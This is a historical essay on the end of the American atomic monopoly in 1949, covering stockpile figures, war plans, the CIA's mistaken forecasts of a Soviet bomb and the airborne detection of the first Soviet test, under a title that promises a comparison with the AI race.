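# The end of the American atomic monopoly in 1949, the crash programmes that followed, and the comparison with a narrowing lead in AI

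## The atomic monopoly and what American plans rested on it, 1945–1949

From July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, a period historians call the American atomic monopoly. It ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years before the date that American intelligence thought most likely. Within little more than a year President Harry Truman had ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb and approved a large rearmament programme. In the same period some American officials argued in public for attacking the Soviet Union while the United States was still ahead. The episode shows how a government reacted when it lost an advantage sooner than it expected, and it can be compared with the narrowing American lead over China in artificial intelligence (AI).

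### The bomb and its material

In a fission bomb, a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which splits into two lighter nuclei and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a small lump of metal, most of these neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain amount, the critical mass, each fission sets off more than one other, and the reaction multiplies until the metal blows itself apart about a millionth of a second later. The designer has to bring the material together faster than it can blow apart. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another. The Nagasaki bomb used a shell of explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it was dense enough to react.

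Physicists in several countries understood the principle of the atomic bomb by 1945, but the obstacle was producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and ordinary chemical processes cannot separate it from the rest because both are the same element. The American plants relied on a weight difference of about one per cent, which meant repeating a slight enrichment over thousands of stages. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it from ordinary uranium, and workers then have to extract it by remote control from intensely radioactive fuel. The uranium and plutonium plants took most of the roughly $2 billion that the United States spent on the wartime bomb project, and their output limited the number of bombs it could build.

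### How small the monopoly was

The supply of bombs set a low ceiling on American plans. In September 1945, when the United States had material for one or two bombs, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) puts the stockpile at two weapons in 1945 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard reference work of American historical statistics, gives higher numbers.

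| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Combined yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The two counts probably describe the same arsenal at different times of year. Each of Gartner's figures is the average of two neighbouring official ones, rounded up where necessary. The figure of 110 for 1948, for example, is halfway between 50 and 170. The official figures also match what other writers give for June. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle 2026), a student essay that draws on the official service histories, puts the inventory at barely fifty in June 1948. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) puts it at about 100 at the end of that year, close to Gartner's number. On this reading the United States had about 190 bombs on the day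 of the Soviet test, and more than half of them were less than a year old. Part of the late surge came from better designs. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 proved a core that gave 75 per cent more yield from the same amount of material, and in March 1949 production began on the first bomb meant for mass manufacture.

The United States also had limited means of delivering its atomic bombs. The Strategic Air Command, set up by the Army Air Forces in March 1946 for long-range bombing, had only 22 aircraft able to carry atomic weapons in 1947 and half its intended manpower, according to Battle. The aircraft were B-29s, the type that had bombed Japan, and each carried a single bomb. They lacked the range to reach much of the Soviet Union from the United States and return, so an attack would have needed overseas bases, and air force leaders privately accepted that some crews would fly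 one way. Battle describes target folders so outdated and inaccurate that crews might not have found their targets at all. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of the Navy, which was competing for the same money, also doubted in 1948 that unescorted bombers could get through Soviet defences to targets "whose locations are not accurately known".

The bombs were not ready either. A civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), held all of them and would hand them over only on the president's order. In the spring of 1947, none was fully assembled. Njolstad reports that the model that made up the 1948 stockpile took a crew of 39 more than two days to put together. Crews would have had to do that work at the forward bases, after the parts had been flown there.

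Few of the people who planned for atomic war knew any of these numbers. Truman refused to give his military planners the precise size of the stockpile, so several war plans called for more bombs than existed. Broiler, a 1947 plan, assumed at least 100. Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that created the AEC, complained of the secrecy in a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). He asked, "Are we strong or weak in the field of atomic weapons?" and said that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

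### Why so much rested on so few bombs

The United States relied on the bomb because it had little else to counter the Soviet army in Europe. It demobilised quickly after 1945, and by 1947 the air force had shrunk from 230 groups, its main fighting units, to 55, of which Battle counts two as operationally effective. For 1948 he gives 175 Soviet and 75 Eastern European divisions against fewer than 20 American and Western European ones. Later research found that many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but American planners worked from the larger figure.

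Truman did not want to close the gap by spending more. In May 1948 he announced that the combined military budget for fiscal year 1950, which ran from July 1949 to June 1950, would not exceed $15 billion. The services asked for $29 billion. A committee that Secretary of Defense James Forrestal appointed to reduce the request concluded that $23.6 billion would only maintain what the services already had. In January 1949 Truman asked Congress for $14.24 billion, partly, according to Battle, because he feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union into war. Congress raised the air force from 48 groups to 58, though the air force had asked for 70. Under this ceiling, atomic bombers looked like the cheapest way to deter an attack on Western Europe. Stuart Symington, the civilian head of the air force, argued in July 1948 that only the fear of atomic retaliation could restrain the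 Soviet Union.

Meanwhile American commitments were growing. From 1947 the Truman administration followed a policy of containment, which aimed to stop the spread of Soviet power without going to war over territory Moscow already controlled. The policy met its hardest test in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air, and in July Truman sent B-29s to Europe, though none was fitted to carry an atomic bomb. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, interprets the move as a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if it had to. The crisis also alarmed the Pentagon, which discovered that it had no guidance on when it might use the bomb or against what. That September the National Security Council, the president's committee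 for foreign and military policy, responded with NSC 30, which required the services to be ready to use "all appropriate means available, including atomic weapons", and left the decision to the president.

War plans had been moving the same way. A 1946 plan in the Pincher series concentrated on oil, because planners believed that seventeen cities held 67 per cent of Soviet production. A later plan, Broiler, called for 34 bombs on 24 cities, seven of them on Moscow. By the end of 1948 the current plan, Trojan, called for the Strategic Air Command to attack seventy urban areas in about thirty days. An atomic air offensive had become the centre of American strategy for a war with the Soviet Union before anyone had worked out what it would achieve.

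### The Harmon report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to assess how the Trojan attack would affect the Soviet war effort. They gave the job to six officers, two each from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, dated 12 May 1949, that the attack would temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It might kill 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the seventy cities and injure or otherwise harm 4 million more. They judged that it would not bring about surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's hold on the country, and that most Soviet citizens would take it as proof that their government had been right about the West and be readier to fight. The Soviet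 Union had lost some 27 million people in the war with Germany and had still won, so this judgement was plausible.

The bombing would not keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe either. The committee thought that the army's ability to advance quickly there, and into the Middle East and the Far East, "would not be seriously impaired". Damage to oil refining would slow the army later, as fuel stocks ran down.

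The committee assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, because its instructions excluded the question of whether the attack would get through. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the findings and said that a separate study was looking at delivery. They also softened the report in places, noting that the oil industry would suffer much more than the average and that the conclusions about morale were informed opinion on a controversial subject. Their caution about morale seems fair, since the committee had only historical reading, psychological studies and interviews as evidence.

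Although Harmon and colleagues found that the bomb could not win a war, they did not advise relying on it less. They called it the only means of quickly inflicting shock and serious damage on the Soviet war effort, described the advantages of using it early as "transcending", and urged every reasonable effort to deliver the largest possible number. The next emergency plan, Offtackle, which the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, still allowed for the bomb's limits. Holloway summarises it as a plan for a long war in which the Western allies would probably lose continental Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1944 and 1945.

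### Monopoly, superiority and the power to win

In 1947 the United States had a monopoly of atomic bombs, but its thirteen bombs and 22 aircraft to carry them could not have beaten the Soviet Union. It kept its atomic superiority, meaning more or better atomic weapons than a rival that also had some, long after the monopoly ended in 1949. *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) reports that by June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could strike back only with one-way bomber flights or by smuggling bombs into American harbours on merchant ships. Ten months after the Soviet test, the American position in bombs and bombers was stronger than at any point during the monopoly. Even so, planners at the Strategic Air Command thought that bombing Moscow into submission would take three months.

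The monopoly let an American president threaten or order an atomic attack without expecting an atomic bomb to fall on London or New York, which superiority alone could not do. Holloway finds that this gave American leaders the confidence to take on new obligations, above all the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which committed the United States to defend Western Europe. The bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, since he feared that any concession would look like weakness. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told his Soviet counterpart that if he did not stop stalling, "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket", but the Soviet side stayed as stubborn as before.

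### How the monopoly came to seem normal

At first, the declared American policy was to give up the monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had made his delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous atomic activity in the world, with rights of inspection and penalties that no country could veto. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. The commission endorsed the American plan at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the talks produced no agreement. Each side had reason to distrust the other's plan. Baruch's would have left the United States as the only country with bombs, or with experience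 of building them, throughout the transition, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

After that failure, Washington had no active plan to end the monopoly, and a growing number of its policies took it for granted. The $15 billion ceiling was tolerable only if the bomb made up for missing divisions. In the summer of 1948, Dingman writes, American statesmen doubted that sending the B-29s had done much to settle the Berlin crisis, but as the details faded they came to believe that atomic weapons could apply force without war.

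Officials knew that the Soviet Union would eventually have the bomb. In November 1948 a National Security Council paper, NSC 20/4, estimated that Soviet forces could match the West in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1955, and it warned against letting the federal budget grow too much. The war plans took even less account of a future Soviet bomb. According to Njolstad, planners did not give the Strategic Air Command the task of destroying the Soviet forces that could deliver atomic weapons against the West, code-named Bravo, until after the Soviet test.

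## Why American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb in 1953

The war planners could put off that task because American intelligence analysts believed a Soviet bomb was still years away. Between October 1946 and September 1949 the analysts forecast when it would arrive at least eight times. Every date they gave, including the earliest they thought possible, fell after the actual test.

### Eight forecasts

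*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) uses Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) records to trace the agency's forecasts of a Soviet bomb. The Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA in 1947, made the first on 31 October 1946. In one paragraph of a general paper on Soviet weapons, its analysts predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953. They warned that any estimate of Soviet production over the next ten years was "at best educated guesswork". In June 1947 the group's nuclear specialists calculated that January 1950 was the "absolute lower limit" for the date of a Soviet bomb. That December an inter-agency committee chaired by the CIA doubted that there would be a bomb before 1953 and was almost certain that there would be none before 1951, but it declined to name a probable date.

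As director of the CIA, Hillenkoetter (1948) sent Truman a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | – |
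| December 1947 | 1951 | none named; doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| January 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets relied on heavy water | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The CIA issued the last of these three weeks after the explosion, when the Air Force had already collected radioactive debris from it.

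Steury observes that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In 1946 the analysts gave a range of dates that began only four months after the actual test. By 1948 they had settled on a single most probable date that was almost four years too late, though they had learned little in between to justify the change. Hillenkoetter told Truman that nothing received since December required a change in the argument, and that the analysts still had to project from American, British and Canadian experience. According to *The Principal Uncertainty*, Houghton's (2013) history of American atomic intelligence, the January 1949 report repeated the July forecast almost word for word.

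Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee came closer in July 1948, forecasting a Soviet bomb by January 1951. But it shared the American belief that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and understood the Soviet programme no better than the Americans did. Houghton finds that American scientific and intelligence leaders assumed after the war that they had years, perhaps decades, to prepare. Opinion varied more outside the agencies. Many of the atomic scientists who wanted international control had warned against underestimating Soviet science, and the test did not surprise them.

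### A timetable from the Manhattan Project

The CIA's nuclear analysts had very little direct information. Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on atomic energy when the war began, and the security ministry ran the plants. By March 1948 the CIA's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union. The analysts therefore worked from what they thought they could measure, such as ore, equipment and the size of factories.

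Many of the analysts came from the intelligence section of the wartime Manhattan Project and brought its methods with them. Lowenhaupt, who was one of them, describes these methods in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. The army engineers who ran the section were used to estimating the shortest time a job could take and then judging how much it would be delayed. The later forecasts follow this pattern, giving mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the date after allowing for delays.

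The analysts based their earliest date for a Soviet bomb on the American timeline. The first American reactor ran in December 1942, and the first American bomb exploded 31 months later, in July 1945. In June 1947 the analysts believed that the Soviets had at most a very small pilot reactor, comparable to the first American one. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950.

Steury argues that the American timetable did not fit the Soviet case, because it left out what the Soviets gained from spies, German scientists, published American reports and knowing that a bomb would work. But its interval between first reactor and bomb was almost exactly right. The first Soviet reactor sustained a chain reaction on 25 December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later. The Soviet advantages may have made up for the devastation of the war. The analysts' minimum was wrong mainly because they began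 counting about half a year too late. Their larger mistake was to add another three years for slippage.

### Buying up ore and blocking exports

American intelligence expected delays in the Soviet programme partly because of a campaign, begun before the war ended, to keep atomic materials out of Soviet hands. In March 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, arranged for the Air Force to destroy the Auergesellschaft works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. The factory had produced uranium metal for Germany and lay in the future Soviet zone of occupation. Houghton reports that 612 bombers took part, and that the Air Force attacked the German army headquarters at Zossen at the same time to hide the purpose of the raid. An Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, soon took control of the main sources of uranium outside the United States. From April 1946 Washington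 also restricted exports of equipment useful in uranium production, such as vacuum pumps.

The Soviet Union did lack good ore. Its ore often contained only one or two per cent uranium, while the United States had a near-monopoly of ore that was at least half uranium. American analysts also assumed that export controls were working. In March 1948 they judged that Soviet atomic plants were close to the limit of their capacity for lack of laboratory equipment. Yet Lowenhaupt reports in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that between late 1946 and 1948 Soviet buyers in New York purchased about $3 million worth of goods, apparently for the atomic programme, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. He was unsure whether the controls had slowed the programme at all, though he thought they had forced Soviet industry to make a wider range of equipment itself.

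American analysts took their figures for Soviet uranium reserves from prewar geological surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that were missing from these figures. In the summer of 1948 the analysts concluded that their estimate of the reserves was too low. They raised the number of bombs they expected the Soviets to have by 1955, but did not change the date they expected for the first one. As late as July 1949, according to the State Department memorandum that circulated that month's forecast, they believed that the Soviets were getting 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, with only 100 to 150 tons coming from within the Soviet Union. Most of the rest came from Saxony and Czechoslovakia.

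### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence against the uranium figures came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant reported in Berlin that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January other reports put the Soviet requirement at 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to make it purer.

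Calcium removes the oxygen or fluorine from uranium compounds, leaving uranium metal that can be used as reactor fuel. The calcium has to be very pure, because even traces of an element such as boron would pass into the uranium, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues checked whether such a large quantity could have another use. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes, and American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. In the summer of 1947 an informant with access to the firm's records brought papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal, east of Moscow. A group under Nikolaus Riehl, who had worked on uranium metal at Auergesellschaft, was producing uranium there. Later that year an American laboratory tested samples of the calcium and found that it met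 American atomic standards.

Thirty tons of calcium a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts inferred that the Soviets were building two reactors to make plutonium, with a combined power of 500 megawatts. They also estimated that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. At 60 tons a month, the oxide would have run out in about seven months, and the oxide and reserves together would have lasted less than four years. The analysts trusted their uranium figures and concluded that the ore could not support the project and that the project was "not proceeding well".

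The Americans trusted an estimate of Soviet uranium that was a guess from old surveys, while the Soviet officials who ordered the calcium knew how much they had. Lowenhaupt later called it hubris that nobody had considered that the Soviets might be planning with full information and that the American figures might be too low.

Even if the uranium figures were correct, they did not justify a late date. The analysts assumed that each ton of uranium irradiated in a reactor would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, so one bomb required 15 to 30 tons of uranium. A reactor needs a much larger load to run, but according to Lowenhaupt, the analysts put the load for two big reactors at about 200 tons. 514 tons of oxide contains more than 400 tons of uranium. A shortage of ore would limit the number of bombs the Soviets could build far more than it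 would delay the first.

The calcium orders also held a clue to the date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld purity requirements based on theory alone. In February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones, which they could do because their first reactor had started up on 25 December 1946. The analysts thought the new figures came from smaller experiments and assumed that the first pilot reactor had started in mid- or late 1947. The forecast of mid-1950 depended on that assumption.

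The CIA's estimators appear to have considered the Bitterfeld information and overruled it, although Burr (2009), in his introduction to a collection of declassified documents on the test, writes that they failed to consider it. The June 1947 report discussed the calcium at length, and Lowenhaupt recalls that the estimators of 1948 and 1949 used new data on the shipments as soon as his group had compiled them. By mid-1949 the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimates allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The estimators ended up assuming one 250-megawatt reactor. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, so their view of the programme's scale was not far off.

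Other officials took the calcium seriously enough to plan sabotage. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh of British intelligence and Charles Campbell of Lowenhaupt's section devised a way to contaminate it with a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well. The AEC supplied the boron. Distillation at Bitterfeld then stopped for about a year, probably because the Soviets had opened their own plant. Welsh's agent also refused to add the boron for fear of being caught. The two governments dropped the plan after the Soviet test.

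### Looking for heavy water

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, either very pure graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In July 1949 the inter-agency committee had firm proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, but had not heard even a rumour of sufficiently pure graphite. It reasoned that if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. It kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because there were signs that they had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. The State Department memorandum called the July 1949 forecast the first to rest on reliable intelligence rather than educated guesses.

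The evidence about heavy water was correct, but according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the plutonium came from a graphite reactor at Combine 817, a secret site near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it would be quicker. Lowenhaupt thought in hindsight that the calcium should have made this clear. A heavy-water reactor tolerates more impurities, so the strict impurity limits the Soviets set at Bitterfeld pointed to graphite. The analysts missed this because the United States used the same very pure uranium in both types of reactor, and they assumed the Soviets would do the same.

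### The Soviet programme, 1945–1949

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that put the atomic project under a special committee chaired by Lavrenti Beria, who had run the secret police. Holloway describes it from then on as a crash programme, meaning one given top priority and resources to reach its goal as fast as possible. In 1946 the Soviet government set a target of about the beginning of 1948 for the first test, which it missed by twenty months. In a memorandum of July 1948, Hillenkoetter told Truman that slow progress had alarmed the top Soviet leadership a year earlier. The report was probably accurate, but the Soviets were behind a 1948 target, and the analysts read the delay as support for 1953. After the test, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December.

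German scientists and German-controlled mines helped the Soviet programme. Riehl's group at Elektrostal turned uranium ore into metal, and he received a Stalin Prize and the title Hero of Socialist Labour after the test. Other groups on the Black Sea coast worked mainly on separating uranium-235, which the first bomb did not need. German scientists had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by the time the Americans captured Werner Heisenberg, the leading German nuclear physicist, so Steury overstates the German contribution when he writes that Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb.

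Espionage helped the Soviets more. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb. Lobner notes in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test* that the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb. Fuchs's wartime papers also reached the German scientists working on uranium separation in the Soviet Union. When some of these scientists came to the West years later, American interrogators noticed that their formulas looked familiar and traced the formulas to Fuchs.

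Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. On that estimate, their first test without it would have come between the summers of 1950 and 1951, still two or three years before the date the CIA thought most probable. Spies could tell the Soviets which design worked and which methods to avoid, but the Soviets had to mine the ore, purify the uranium and build the reactor themselves. American analysts assumed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project, and they still assumed this in July 1950, months after Fuchs's arrest. The assumption was hard to defend even in 1946. Houghton describes how army investigators had found during the war that scientists at Berkeley were passing secrets to a Communist Party official who met Soviet diplomats.

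### Was it a small error?

On 17 October 1949 Hillenkoetter told the congressional committee on atomic energy, "I don't think we were taken by surprise", and said that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months. Senator McMahon, the chairman, then read out the forecasts naming mid-1953. Senator Eugene Millikin called them a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence from Russia like groceries.

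Willard Machle, the head of the CIA's scientific intelligence office, had already conceded much more in a memorandum to Hillenkoetter on 29 September. He wrote of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant estimates of Soviet ore based on prewar geology. Steury reads this as a criticism of the analysts, who could not put together what the collectors had found. According to Houghton, Machle also blamed the CIA's clandestine branch for collecting too little scientific intelligence and other agencies for refusing to accept the CIA as coordinator. Machle had reason to spread the blame, since his own office was responsible for the subject.

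Steury also suggests that the analysts were scientists who were used to hard data and distrusted informants. This may explain their judgement of June 1947, when the geological figures looked more solid than reports from Bitterfeld, but not why they kept to it after they had shipping documents and laboratory tests. He also points out that none of the roughly eighty estimates that the CIA's main analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt specifically with the Soviet bomb. The subject was not neglected, however, because the inter-agency committee was reporting on it twice a year. Houghton contrasts the failure with Groves's wartime success in establishing that Germany had no bomb. But Groves's investigators had followed the Allied armies into German laboratories, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt gives the most convincing explanation, which is that the analysts treated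 their uranium figures as settled and discounted better evidence that conflicted with them.

Hillenkoetter's defence holds only if mid-1950 counts as the forecast. But in July 1948 he had told Truman that a Soviet bomb by then was only remotely possible, and had given mid-1953 as the date to expect. The test came about ten months before mid-1950, so even a planner who prepared for the earliest date would have been late. The forecast of July 1949 was meant to be cautious. According to the State Department memorandum, military planners used these reports and put a premium on safety, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their problems reasonably quickly.

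## Detecting the Soviet test and the first reactions, September–October 1949

The United States almost had no means of detecting a Soviet bomb test because officials believed a Soviet bomb was years away. Lewis Strauss, a Wall Street banker, joined the AEC in April 1947 and asked within a week whether anyone was watching for a Soviet test. Nobody was. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996), a first-hand account by Naval Research Laboratory scientists, reports that General Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, both thought at the time that the Soviets were ten years from success. Strauss took the matter to Forrestal, then Secretary of the Navy, who had assumed that the services were already keeping watch. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the task to the Army Air Forces,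 two days before they became a separate service. The new Air Force set up a secret office for it, known as AFOAT-1.

### A system built ahead of the forecast

Instruments can detect a distant atomic test by sound waves in the air, shock waves in the ground, or radioactive debris carried by the wind. Oppenheimer distrusted the debris method because he thought a bomb exploded at high altitude would leave particles too few and too small to collect. In December 1947 an advisory panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that suitable instruments existed. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* describes how Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of a small Boston firm called Tracerlab, spent most of a night in March 1948 doing calculations and concluded that the vaporised bomb would condense into larger particles as it cooled. American tests at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific that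 spring proved him right. Filters caught debris thousands of miles away, while the acoustic and seismic instruments gave disappointing results.

Money was harder to get. Northrup and Rock (1966), in *The Detection of Joe 1*, an insiders' account from the CIA's classified journal, describe repeated disputes over funding with a Defense Department committee that Oppenheimer also chaired at first. The committee would pay for little beyond collecting debris, and the programme's request for $30 million shrank to $12 million and then to $6 million. Official forecasts that a Soviet bomb was still years away probably weakened the case for funding.

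Regular detection flights were running by the spring of 1949. Each day one aircraft flew from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska to the North Pole and back, and another flew to Japan. They were weather-reconnaissance B-29s with filter papers mounted outside. Their crews did not know what they were looking for, only that at intervals they had to depressurise the aircraft and put in a fresh sheet of paper.

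Before September 1949 the system raised 111 alerts, all of them false. Most came from volcanoes and other natural variations in radioactivity. Some aircraft also kept registering radioactive air until someone realised they had picked up contamination at Eniwetok.

### Alert 112

On the evening of Saturday 3 September, a field unit in Alaska reported that a filter exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet on a flight from Japan gave 85 counts a minute. AFOAT-1 had lowered its alert level from 100 counts to 50 only a month earlier, although a second filter paper from the same aircraft gave 153, which would also have exceeded the old level.

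In AFOAT-1's Washington centre, a chart from Friday's intelligence briefing still gave 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Over the Labor Day weekend the staff plotted how fast the sample's radioactivity was fading, because fission products decay at a different rate from natural radioactivity. The curve increasingly resembled that of fresh fission products. They also sent out more aircraft. Northrup and Rock report that between 3 and 16 September, 92 special flights covered the area from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute.

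On 9 September, Hillenkoetter (1949) told Truman in *Report of Surveillance* of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific and listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and waste or an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. A volcano was a serious possibility because one had erupted north of Japan on 2 September.

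By then the contaminated air had crossed North America and was heading for Britain. With Truman's permission, American officials warned the British government, which ordered special flights. These found more traces north of Scotland. Burr points out that the next routine British flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed the evidence.

### Dating the explosion and identifying the bomb

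A fission bomb creates many radioactive isotopes at the same instant, in known proportions, and each then decays at its own rate. Any two of them can serve as a clock. Barium-140, for example, loses half its atoms in about 13 days and zirconium-95 in about 64. After two weeks some 47 per cent of the barium remains and 86 per cent of the zirconium, so the ratio of barium to zirconium has fallen to about 54 per cent of its starting value. If the ratio was R₀ at the explosion and is R when a chemist measures it, the time elapsed is

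t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the decay constants of the two isotopes, each equal to 0.693 divided by the half-life.

Tracerlab's chemists in Berkeley, California, dissolved the filters, separated out barium, cerium, molybdenum, zirconium and other elements, and calculated when each had formed, which they called its radioactive birthday. The birthdays matched, as they would after a bomb explosion. Debris from a reactor accident would give a spread of dates, because a reactor builds up its fission products over weeks or months, and a volcano produces no fresh fission products. Tracerlab put the explosion at 00:00 GMT on 29 August, which was an hour too early. The Weather Bureau, working independently, traced the air masses back to a point over Asia between 27 and 29 August.

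The debris also held evidence of the bomb's design. Plutonium and uranium-235 split into the same kinds of fragments but in different proportions. Silver-111, which was in the samples, forms many times more often from plutonium. The samples also contained neptunium-239, which forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Los Alamos irradiated a calibration sample over the weekend of 10 September so that Tracerlab could estimate how much uranium this implied. The result pointed to a large amount of ordinary uranium close to the core. AFOAT-1 concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper, a heavy shell that reflects neutrons back into the core and holds it together slightly longer. The Nagasaki bomb had the same arrangement.

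This resemblance was a strong hint of massive espionage, but *Invention & Technology* goes too far in treating it as proof, because plutonium and a uranium tamper were a sensible choice for anyone building a first bomb.

The Navy had its own evidence. Friedman and his colleagues had noticed in early 1948 that their radiation readings rose when it rained, and set up corrugated aluminium roofs of 1,000 square feet in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, to collect the water. Aluminium sulphate, which city waterworks use to settle silt, carried the radioactive particles to the bottom of the tank. Strong signals appeared at Kodiak during rainfall from 6 September. The material extracted from the water gave tens of thousands of counts a minute, while a filter the Air Force sent the laboratory gave only a few. The Navy scientists had asked for $80,000 to build a network of such stations, compared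 with $32 million for the Air Force's flights. Critics objected that the network would work only if rain fell in the right place, though Friedman and colleagues write that in later years it always did. After Truman's announcement, Navy chemists separated a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak water, and a chemist in California found that its isotopes matched an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

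The Air Force asked a panel under Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the war, to review the findings. Oppenheimer was a member. Los Alamos had analysed a separate sample and agreed with Tracerlab, and the Navy and the British also gave their results. On 20 September the panel reported to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, that the evidence fitted a bomb similar in composition to the one the United States had tested near Alamogordo, New Mexico, in July 1945. Four days earlier the Defense Department's research board, acting on a study it had commissioned in the spring, had ordered a stop to further spending on long-range detection. Its chairman agreed to reverse the order.

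### Truman's announcement

Truman received the panel's conclusion on 20 September according to *Invention & Technology*, or on 21 September according to Lynch (2019) in *How the U.S. Detected Russia's First Nuclear Test*. He was not easily persuaded. David Lilienthal, chairman of the AEC, urged him to tell the public at once, but Truman held back. In January 1953, days after leaving office, he told a reporter that he was still not convinced the Russians had a working bomb, although they had tested three by then.

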